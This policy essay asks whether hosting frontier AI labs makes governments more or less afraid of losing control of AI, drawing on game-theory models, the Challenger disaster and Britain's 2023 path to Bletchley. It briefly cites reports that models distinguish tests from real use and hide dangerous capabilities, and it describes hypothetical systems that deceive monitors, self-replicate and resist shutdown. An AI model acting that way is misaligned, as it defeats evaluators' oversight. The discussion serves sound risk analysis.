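# Does hosting frontier AI labs make governments more afraid of losing control of AI?

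## The two views and what would count as evidence

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and most of them work in the United States or China. Officials in those countries, and in a few others, can invite the researchers in, ask for private briefings and sometimes examine a model before its release. Most governments have no such company in their country and learn about new models when everyone else does. This difference in access very likely affects how officials think about the dangers of advanced AI, including the danger that humans lose control of it, but it is much less clear whether having more access makes them more or less afraid.

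According to the alarm view, officials close to the technology see the danger sooner and fear it more. According to the overconfidence view, closeness leads officials to trust the firms, want them to succeed and believe they can manage a technology they can see. No published study seems to measure the effect of hosting labs across countries. The available evidence is the record of how particular governments behaved and one survey of 111 US national security professionals.

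### Hosts, and what officials might fear

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A host country is one where such a company has its headquarters or main research staff, though countries can be hosts to different degrees.

The United States hosts the most frontier labs. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are based there (GZERO Media, 2023), as is Anthropic. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold counted a dozen or more American labs working on frontier models. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, are close behind, and Arnold adds that the leading Chinese firms have close ties to the state and must assist it at any time. France has Mistral, which he lists among the European frontier labs. Google DeepMind is in London, but Google has owned it since 2014,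 so British officials can meet the researchers while the profits and final decisions belong to an American parent. That makes Britain more informative than its size suggests. If profit causes overconfidence, Britain should show less of it than the United States does.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It treats this separately from malicious use, or misuse, where a person deliberately does harm with an AI system that works as its user wishes. A criminal who breaks into a hospital network with a chatbot's help is committing misuse. A system that deceives its monitors, copies itself to new servers and resists shutdown would be a step towards loss of control.

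Other definitions are looser. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as out of control when its developers can no longer reliably predict or steer it. The paper also describes a scale from "deviation", whose effects are mild and reversible, to "strict" loss of control, which is severe and hard to stop. Two officials can therefore both say they worry about losing control but mean events of very different severity.

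Nobody knows the right amount of worry. Bengio and colleagues record that experts disagree about whether outcomes such as human extinction are plausible. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". They explicitly separate this rating of the evidence's quality from any estimate of probability. The studies cover systems from mid-2025 or earlier, which Uuk and colleagues say are a generation behind the frontier. Calm alone therefore does not show that an official is overconfident. Overconfidence means believing that a hazard is under control more firmly than the evidence supports, and showing it requires examining what the official knew and how they reasoned from it.

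### Why unequal fear matters

If rival powers restrain themselves because both fear losing control, then it matters a good deal whether they fear it equally. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer a model in which this can be worked out. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work) or to pause. The key quantity is C, the cost of an uncontrolled system, on a scale where winning the race safely is worth 1. A state should pause when C is at least

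- W(1 − e^(−B))P / (1 − s) − 1, if its rival pauses too;
- sW(e^B − 1)P / (1 − s) − 1, if its rival races.

Here W is the winner's advantage (1 means winner takes all) and P is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The safety level of a racing state is s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85, meaning a 15% risk of catastrophe. B is the boost from cutting corners, equal to (1 − s) divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with that uncertainty at 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

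If both governments put C at 3, each will pause if the other does, so a joint pause can hold, although each still has to trust the other. If one government instead puts C at 1, it races whatever its rival does. The other then races too, because its estimate of 3 is far below the 8.9 at which it would pause alone. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave unequal beliefs to future work, so this unequal case extends their model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the risks alike. They conclude that the incentives will favour acceleration until coordination rests on common knowledge of the risks. It is uncertain whether hosts and non-hosts, or two hosts with different ties to their labs, will come to share that knowledge.

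A serious objection is that fear may not restrain anyone. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe does not affect a player's decision to delay or deploy. A Lowy Institute commentary makes the same argument, saying that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite result for two competing firms. When the risk of disaster is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and only pacing remains. Much of the disagreement appears to come from what the models assume about coming second. Fudenberg and Koh let a trailing firm keep earning until a disaster happens, whereas the preemption model leaves little for whoever comes second. How much shared fear restrains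 the players therefore depends on how bad it is to come second, and there is no agreement about that.

The same issue arises in the debate on deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state would feel threatened because the rival might lose control of its system, or might keep control and dominate everyone else. Fear of domination alone could therefore sustain deterrence, because it gives a state reason to stop its rival. But apart from the threat of attack, a government's main reason to stop its own bid is the fear of losing control.

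*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that MAIM can deter only if the main players already believe in it, and some may not be aware of it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) assumes that Chinese analysts are just as alert as American ones. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is less sure, because a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that today's kind of model will scale to superintelligence. He gives about 70% to the premise that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States reaches superintelligence alone, and only about 25% to the whole argument. One of the policy options he lists is to raise China's concern about the risks of racing. That may be hard, because a host government's fear, even when sincere, does not automatically spread to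 other governments. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that American safety talk can look, from Beijing, just like a strategy of denying China key components.

### The alarm view

The most concrete argument for the alarm view is that a government with access to unreleased models can see some new capabilities before other governments do. Developers have these capabilities in-house before they release them, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before a rival responds, and the harder mutual restraint becomes.

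Officials near a lab also hear things that researchers would not publish while their employer is watching. Some governments hire from the labs, and the recruits bring their worries as well as their expertise. If a system escapes its makers' control, the host country's ministers will be the first to face questions, and that prospect may make them take the risk more seriously beforehand. All of this is plausible, but nobody has measured how much any of these channels adds to governments' worry.

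There is at least some evidence that governments know less about AI developments at distant labs. Arnold recounts that senior policymakers from both the Biden and the Trump administrations professed surprise when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. American officials had no DeepSeek researchers to consult. But many leading American developers also professed surprise, so the episode may have more to do with the difficulty of predicting AI progress than with officials' distance from the lab.

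### The overconfidence view

The overconfidence view starts from ordinary trust. People who meet regularly and find each other competent and sincere tend to assume that the other side has the problem under control. A researcher who voices worries may even reassure an official, who concludes that someone conscientious is handling the problem.

Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told GZERO Media that leading AI companies also bring their host country talent, economic activity, national security gains and a prominent place in international talks on standards. An official who decides that the technology may be uncontrollable has to accept that one of the country's best assets is a liability, which people are reluctant to do.

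Officials also depend on the firms for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and so turn to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. The risk is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve or echo the industry they oversee. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture can happen without corruption, because regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know so much more than they do. That paper argues against a central government regulator. Both papers discuss regulation in general, and neither measures anyone's fear of losing control of AI.

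A captured official agrees with the firms, so dependence can make officials sound either alarmed or overconfident, depending on what the firms are saying at the time. In September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several other American firms voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention could mostly protect the incumbents' profits. Officials who echoed the executives would have sounded alarmed.

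Finally, being close to something can make it feel manageable. GZERO Media reasoned that Washington can better control the technology giants because they are based in the United States. That may well be true, but an official could mistake authority over the companies for control over their models. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a related "certainty trough," in which doubt about a technology is lowest among its committed users and higher among its makers and opponents.

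### What information does to a careful official

Whether closeness to frontier labs should raise or lower a government's alarm depends heavily on the kind of information it brings. The small calculation below illustrates this using only invented numbers.

An official starts out 5% confident that some danger is real. A lab then issues a warning. Labs issue such a warning with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not, since they may be mistaken, or may want attention, or rules that suit them. By Bayes' rule the official's new probability is

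(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 9.5%.

Suppose instead that the warning comes from an independent test, which raises it with the same probability, 0.6, if the danger is real, but only 0.06 if it is not. The same calculation now gives a probability of about 34% that the danger is real. Both warnings are equally likely when the danger is real, but the test's warning is stronger evidence because the test rarely gives a false alarm.

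If the lab issues no warning, the official's estimate should drop to about 2.9%, and after a clean test to about 2.2%. For both the lab and the test, the possible estimates average exactly 5% when weighted by how often each result occurs. In general, an official who follows Bayesian reasoning cannot expect in advance that more information will, on average, make them more afraid. Officials near the labs knowing more is therefore not enough to support the alarm view, which also requires that the danger is real or that officials started out too relaxed. If the danger is real, this official's estimate rises to about 22% on average after the test, but only to about 7% after the lab's warning or silence.

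Closeness can also cause unwarranted alarm. Suppose the official hears the lab's warning from three of its researchers and treats them as independent sources. The official's estimate ends up near 30%, close to where the good test would have put it, even though the researchers may only be repeating one another.

### What each view predicts

The two views differ most clearly on timing. If the alarm view is right, worry in a host government should rise after officials gain private access, and before it rises among the public or in governments without a lab. If the overconfidence view is right, worry should fade as officials have more contact with the labs, and return mainly after a failure too visible to explain away. If worry jumps everywhere at once after a public release that anyone can try, that is weak evidence for or against either view.

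Officials within one government should also differ in how worried they are. If the alarm view is right, those who examine models or talk to researchers should be the most worried. If the overconfidence view is right, those who deal with the firms most from day to day should be the calmest, and the alarm should come from colleagues who have little contact with the firms. Both views could be right about different people. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model and a minister who tries to attract a data centre both have direct contact with a frontier developer, but they learn different things from it.

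Another test is to compare hosts with non-hosts. The United States and Britain should be more afraid than Canada or Australia if the alarm view is right, and less afraid if the overconfidence view is right. This is probably the weakest of the tests. There are few hosts, they differ from other countries in many ways, and a government with no lab to lose gives up little by passing strict rules, so it can pass them without being especially afraid. Changes within one country are better evidence. When the US administration changed in January 2025, the labs stayed where they were, so hosting alone cannot explain any swing in official alarm that followed.

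### How the record can mislead

The most common mistake is probably to read fear of misuse as fear of losing control. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped talks with China would keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", which is a worry about who has the models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that such talks will begin with cybersecurity and biological misuse, and only "potentially" reach loss of control. References to "control" can also be misread. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was about what humans should refuse to delegate, and two leaders could make it without believing that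 AI might ever escape anyone's control.

Statements, new institutions and binding action are also different kinds of evidence. Roussel and colleagues cite the 2023 US executive order on AI, the Bletchley summit of the same year and the AI safety institutes that followed as signs that fear of losing control already drives state policy. But governments worried only about cyberattacks, or eager to shape international standards, might have done much the same. Nor does a lack of restraint prove that a government is unafraid, because if the preemption model is even roughly right, a government could be very afraid and still race.

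Fear of losing control of AI can also lead officials to seek contact with labs. Worried officials ask for briefings, push for testing and apply for jobs in the bodies that do it. An evaluation team that is more anxious than the rest of its government may have been more anxious before it saw any models. What an official said before first meeting with a lab is therefore better evidence than anything they said afterwards.

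The labs have a large say in what officials see. A firm can brief officials on its safeguards without mentioning an unreleased model. Pre-deployment testing, in which outside evaluators examine a model before release, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In the invented example, suppose this halves the test's chance of catching a real danger, from 0.6 to 0.3. A clean result should then lower the official's estimate of the danger from 5% to about 3.8%. An official who still lowers it to 2.2%, because the test used to be better or because the people who ran it seemed so capable, is overconfident in the strict sense as a result of being close to the lab.

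## Missiles, the space shuttle and nuclear plants: does closeness to a hazard raise or lower fear?

Sociologists and accident investigators have studied how closeness to several older technologies affects people's confidence in them. Some of the people they studied were in a position much like that of a minister dealing with AI labs, because they depended on a dangerous machine that others had built and assessed.

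### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie developed the idea of the certainty trough in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he argues that confidence in a technology does not simply rise with closeness to it, so it is an oversimplification to expect the people closest to it to trust it most and the ignorant to fear it.

The United States tested its long-range nuclear missiles over the ocean, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic, so specialists had to infer their wartime accuracy from these tests. They knew how many assumptions that took, and many had private doubts. The officers and officials who planned around the missiles received a finished figure and doubted it least. Doubt was also high among people who favoured a different weapon. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, wanted more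 spending on bombers and made the unreliability of missiles a campaign issue.

The dip in the middle probably has two causes. A figure tends to lose its caveats as it passes from the people who calculate it to the people who use it. The users have also usually committed money or a career to the programme by then, whereas opponents have no such commitment and have a motive to look for flaws.

The curve is only a sketch, though, and a reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), points out that its horizontal axis mixes closeness to the technical work with political allegiance. Goldwater doubted missiles because he preferred bombers, and living further from a guidance laboratory would not have made him doubt them more. Governments without a frontier lab are far from the technology but mostly not opposed to it, so the trough gives little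 reason to expect them to be especially worried.

The idea is hard to apply to AI for a second reason. People who doubted a missile doubted that it would work. An official who doubts that AI will work as well as its makers promise may be less afraid of losing control of it, because a weak system is easier to contain. The comparison holds only if "certainty" means certainty that the makers can control their systems.

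### When the makers are the confident ones

The trough also assumes that makers are good judges of what they have made. Myanna Lahsen challenged this in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of the scientists who build general circulation models, the computer simulations used to project climate change. She observed the modellers at work and interviewed them and the atmospheric scientists around them. She found it hard to separate makers from users, because a scientist who builds one part of a model relies on other groups for the rest. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see the models' shortcomings.

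The critics of the models she describes worked close to them. Many were meteorologists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado who wanted a chance to check the models and complained of the modellers' "fortress mentality". Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006) reproduces the passage. That blog was hostile to climate modellers, and people who feel shut out are not neutral either. Isaac Held, a climate modeller, replied in the comments that some of his colleagues oversell their work and others are too critical of it, and that most spend the bulk of their time comparing models with observations.

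Lahsen's objection seriously weakens the claim about the left-hand side of the curve, where the makers stand. If she is right, makers don't necessarily doubt what they make, and a government that hires from the labs could take on their blind spots along with their worries. Her objection weakens the claim about the middle much less, because nothing in her study suggests that people who merely receive a model's results are good at spotting its flaws. The users who did spot flaws knew the atmosphere well from their own training and wanted to test the models against it.

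### Challenger's odds

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

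Management had evidence against its figure. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's boosters, and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000, and each shuttle had two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk per flight. NASA officials answered that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

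Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in the loss of the vehicle, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is roughly what the engineers had estimated.

Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines, a separate system from the boosters, don't fit neatly with the common account that engineers understood the risk and managers didn't.

| Who gave the estimate | Position | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
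|---|---|---|
| An independent engineer | Consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | Worked on the engines for the customer | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne | Built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | Received the Marshall engineers' reports | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were about 33 times more optimistic than the customer's engineers, which fits Lahsen's account better than MacKenzie's. Management's confidence does fit MacKenzie's certainty trough. But the most worried person was an outsider with technical knowledge and, presumably, less at stake.

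He may have been too worried, since the main engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights. If the chance had been 2 in 100 on each flight, the probability of no such loss would have been about 7%, compared with 64% at the Marshall engineers' estimate of 1 in 300. This is a rough check, because NASA improved the engines after 1986 and a mission can fail without the loss of the vehicle. Feynman also gathered several of these estimates in informal interviews, so each row may represent very few people.

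He offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have believed it because they communicated too little with their own engineers, or they may have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding. Only the first is overconfidence, but the two can look identical from outside, as they can with a minister who calls AI manageable while trying to attract an AI company.

### How a known fault became acceptable

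Challenger was lost because of its O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the boosters. NASA kept flying the shuttle even though it knew that hot gas had eroded the rings on earlier flights, which they were not designed to withstand. In one case the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Tests suggested that the ring would fail only at three times that depth, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which is a failure of the design even if the bridge doesn't collapse.

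The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying how this happened. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she found that NASA's managers had the information and had heard warnings, but had made a mistake rather than committed misconduct. She called the process the normalization of deviance. Engineers would find damage, analyse it, apply a fix and conclude that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle would then return safely. The next time they found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Feynman had likened the flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is no reason to feel safe about the second. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan rejected the comparison because the people involved sincerely thought that their analysis and the safe returns had shown the shuttle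 was safe to fly.

Times Higher Education quotes her as saying that the belief in an acceptable risk took hold among the managers and engineers who worked most closely on the problem. Some engineers warned about the cold before the last launch, but according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers. Close contact therefore led to both the long acceptance of the fault and the last-minute alarm.

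The shuttle's safe returns were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79%, and if it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. By Bayes' rule, those flights should have shifted the odds toward the lower figure by a factor of less than 1.3. The loss of the 25th flight then shifted them toward the higher figure by a factor of 1,000.

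Vaughan, in *System Effects*, attributes the failure of oversight to what she calls structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was, although nobody was concealing it. Before each launch NASA held a four-level review that was open and deliberately adversarial. But the senior people in it depended on the project groups for their engineering analysis, so each level mostly confirmed what the level below had decided. NASA's internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking and could not run their own tests. Problems reached them only if the engineers had already classed them as serious. An outside safety panel was independent but visited infrequently.

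NASA replaced managers and reorganised its safety offices after 1986. Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and engineers had come to accept the strikes in the same way.

Feynman's criticism of the shuttle programme did not extend to its flight software, where he saw no sign of the gradual self-deception he had found with the boosters and engines. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. This group worked as closely with the shuttle as anyone, but its job was to find faults, and it ran its own tests.

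### Living beside a nuclear plant

Residents near nuclear plants live with the hazard and may earn a living from the plant, but most have no technical access to it.

*NIMBY, CLAMP, and the Location of New Nuclear-Related Facilities* (Greenberg, 2009) reports a survey of 2,101 people who lived within 50 miles of 11 major American nuclear sites and 600 people elsewhere in the country. About 34% favoured building new nuclear power plants at existing sites, and about half favoured putting new waste facilities or laboratories there. Supporters tended to be familiar with their local site, trust the people responsible for it and worry little about it. This fits the overconfidence view, but these are correlations, and trust may come before familiarity as easily as after it.

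This kind of calm can be fragile. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2013) compared separate samples of residents near China's Tianwan nuclear plant before and after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Residents' perception of the risk went from limited to great, although nothing had changed at Tianwan itself, and those who lived close to the plant were among the groups most sensitive to the news. In *From the Familiar to the Extraordinary*, Parkhill, Pidgeon and colleagues (2010) describe something similar on a smaller scale among people they interviewed near British nuclear power stations. Residents mostly treated the station as an ordinary part of the landscape, but now and then an event made it frightening again.

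None of these studies isolates the effect of distance. People who fear radiation can avoid moving near a plant, people who work there move in, and companies prefer to build where the locals are willing, so residents may have been calm before the plant arrived. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people, including those who moved away, from before a plant opened until well after. By contrast, officials who work on AI safety were probably more worried than average before they took the job.

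### Compton and the burning atmosphere

The closest historical match for the fear of losing control of AI may be a fear from the start of the atomic bomb project. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to a group of physicists at Berkeley that a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen, starting a reaction that could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, reported the concern to Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's work in Chicago.

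In the popular story, Compton decided to stop the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than three in a million. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him. According to Buck, the calculated chance came out slightly below his limit. In Compton's own memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), he and Oppenheimer set no numerical limit, but agree that the bombs must never be made unless the calculations give a firm and reliable conclusion that they cannot explode the air or the sea.

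Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, denied in 1976 that anyone had found a probability of three in a million and said the reaction was impossible. Robert Serber, who was also at Berkeley that summer, recalled that the question was open for only a few hours and that Oppenheimer had made a mistake in mentioning it to Compton at all. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first explosions. They found that the burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it, but they still considered further work highly desirable.

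There is good evidence that Compton was alarmed, but his threshold is doubtful. He was a distinguished physicist, but on this question he relied on other people's calculations, much as a science adviser would. Because he was close to the theorists, he heard about the worry years before the public could have, and he seems to have taken it more seriously than Bethe did. This supports the alarm view and runs against the trough, which implies that Compton, who relied on the results, should have been calmer than Bethe. The reassurance, however, came from the same small group that wanted to build the bomb. They were right, and a physical calculation could settle the matter. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for whether humans will lose control of an AI system.

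### What to expect of ministers and advisers

A minister in a host country is in a position more like that of NASA's senior managers than that of its engineers. The minister hears conclusions that have passed through several people, and usually has reasons to want the programme to continue. Vaughan's account suggests that who did the analysis behind the briefings will matter more than how many briefings there are. If every briefing relies on the companies' own assessments, more briefings should make the minister calmer without providing better grounds for calm.

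Advisers are harder to predict. One who comes from a lab may bring either the doubts or the confidence of people who build the technology, and the evidence from missiles and climate models supports both possibilities. Compton's example suggests that an adviser who knows enough to understand a frightening argument, but doesn't have time to check it, can become more alarmed than the specialists who raised it.

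Government testers will probably worry more than the ministers they report to if they can choose their own tests and don't depend on the companies for money or access. Without that independence, they would be in the same position as NASA's internal safety staff. Even independent testers could get used to a warning sign if they see it in many models and nothing terrible follows.

Each release that passes without disaster is also likely to reassure officials more than it should, as the 24 safe shuttle flights reassured NASA. A visible failure should then make fear jump suddenly, perhaps more among those who had been comfortable with the risk. Overconfidence will be harder to prove than it was at NASA, because ministers have no record for advanced AI comparable to the 2,900 earlier rocket flights that NASA's managers could consult.

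## Britain in 2023: from a light-touch policy to the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the British government planned no new AI law and mentioned the risk of human extinction only in passing. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then met the heads of three frontier labs. By November the government had announced an institute to test AI models, and 27 other countries and the European Union had joined it in a statement about "catastrophic" harm. This sequence seems to fit the alarm view, but other events in the same months could also explain the change.

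| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, its most capable model so far |
| 22 March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training more powerful models |
| 29 March | The government publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| April | The government sets up the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
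| 30 May | Hundreds of experts, including those three executives, publish a one-sentence statement on extinction risk |
| 12 June | Sunak announces that the three labs will give Britain early or priority access to models |
| 26 October | Sunak speaks at the Royal Society about the risks of AI |
| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |

### What the government already believed in March

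The government set out its policy in a white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Ministers wanted Britain to be the best place in the world to build, test and use AI. They asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, but gave the principles no legal force at first because early legislation might burden businesses.

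They also planned a central team to watch for risks that no single regulator covers. These would include "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). In the same passage, they warned that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk instead of intervening every time.

At least some officials therefore had the most extreme risk in mind eight weeks before Sunak's meeting. It is unclear who put that risk in the white paper, and the idea could have come from outside the labs. Cambridge, for example, has had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) since 2012. In CSER's response to the white paper, a researcher called the passage encouraging and offered to advise the government on putting it into practice.

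The Taskforce also came before the meeting. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) dates it to about a month earlier and describes it as modelled on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI firms, helped design it that spring. He told TIME, in a separate profile, that governments had protocols for communicating with one another but had none for OpenAI and Anthropic until 2023. Sunak's government was therefore in contact with the labs, through Clifford, before the prime minister met their chief executives on 24 May.

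### What the executives told Sunak

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak at Downing Street on 24 May. Their joint statement, in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It does not record who raised which risk or how long they discussed each.

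Later accounts differ on who warned whom. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that it began with a polite discussion of economic opportunities, and that Sunak then surprised his visitors by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled the executives describing systems that were improving faster and faster and would greatly affect jobs, national security and the work of government. He said that even they had not expected such rapid progress.

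The dates in the first account are puzzling, because the declaration came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, which would mean that he or his advisers were already in touch with the people organising it. Or the two sources may have confused separate events when they spoke to a journalist well over a year later. They also said that on the day of the meeting Sunak invited the executives to the November summit, whereas Clifford has dated the decision to hold a summit to "the summer".

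Both accounts could be broadly true. Sunak may already have been worried before the meeting and become more worried because of it. If so, whoever briefed him beforehand was partly responsible for his alarm.

The fullest testimony on what the labs showed officials comes from Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), which MPs took six days after the summit. Clifford, who had been one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, based his argument mainly on investment. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million, and he expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment had reliably produced more capable systems, but nobody, including the makers, could predict what a new one would be able to do. He thought existing models posed relatively little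 risk, and called the moment "the calm before the storm".

Anyone who followed the industry could have made this argument. Clifford, Mian and Sunak don't describe any private demonstration or unreleased model that changed their minds. They may have seen things they couldn't discuss, but the labs and the government were still negotiating the detailed terms of access as late as November. Testing therefore can't explain the alarm that Sunak's government felt in the spring and summer, which led it to set up the tests.

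In 2023 the labs mostly supplied their own testimony, which is rather weak evidence, like the lab's warning in the earlier invented example. The three chief executives were not fully independent sources, because Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and all three men had spent years in the same debates about AI safety. But they were also competitors, and warning that their products might be dangerous was not an obvious way to sell them.

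Meeting a chief executive was not enough on its own to alarm a government, either. On the same European trip, Altman met leading politicians in Spain, Poland, France and Germany, but none of those governments held its own safety summit or set up its own testing institute that year. The British had contact beyond a single meeting, and had Google DeepMind in London, but they also seem to have been more willing to listen.

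### From the Taskforce to the summit

On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks. He announced that the three labs would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what this access meant.

According to TIME, the government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, which would have allowed deeper tests than typing questions into a chat window. The labs refused to hand over their most valuable intellectual property. Officials dropped the request, since they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have asked. They decided to keep the labs cooperative rather than antagonise them and risk losing access altogether. The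 government did get the labs to promise not to log its tests. The episode shows an early form of the dependence that the overconfidence view warns about. The officials gave up access to the weights, but there is no sign that the episode made them less worried.

The Taskforce changed during these months. The joint statement of 24 May mentions its £100 million alongside plans to build up British AI capability, improve public services and advance safety. By October, Sunak was presenting the same money as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided. The government had committed the money before the meeting, but the emphasis on safety grew afterwards.

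The people running the Taskforce probably had much to do with that. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. The New York Times reported that he had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Taskforce hired researchers from universities and the AI industry. He said he had worried that they might not come, but many wanted to, because people in the industry agreed that the industry should not be "marking its own homework". The Taskforce's advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Yoshua Bengio, an academic who had already signed the open letter calling for a pause.

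By the autumn, Sunak was talking publicly about loss of control. In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak 2023), he put it last in a list of risks that began with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime. He said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what some people call superintelligence. He quoted the declaration on extinction, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this risk at the moment and that some experts thought it would never happen. He was acting anyway because so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning about it.

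In March the government called this risk low in probability, and in October the prime minister called it unlikely. Contact with the labs doesn't seem to have changed the official estimate much. But it may have brought the subject far more attention, moving it from a box in a policy document to the centre of a prime minister's speech.

The government published its own analysis of the risks on the day of the speech, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. In one of the papers, the Government Office for Science found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems that humans failed to control, but noted that many experts considered such a threat very unlikely. This cautious conclusion was close to what Sunak said.

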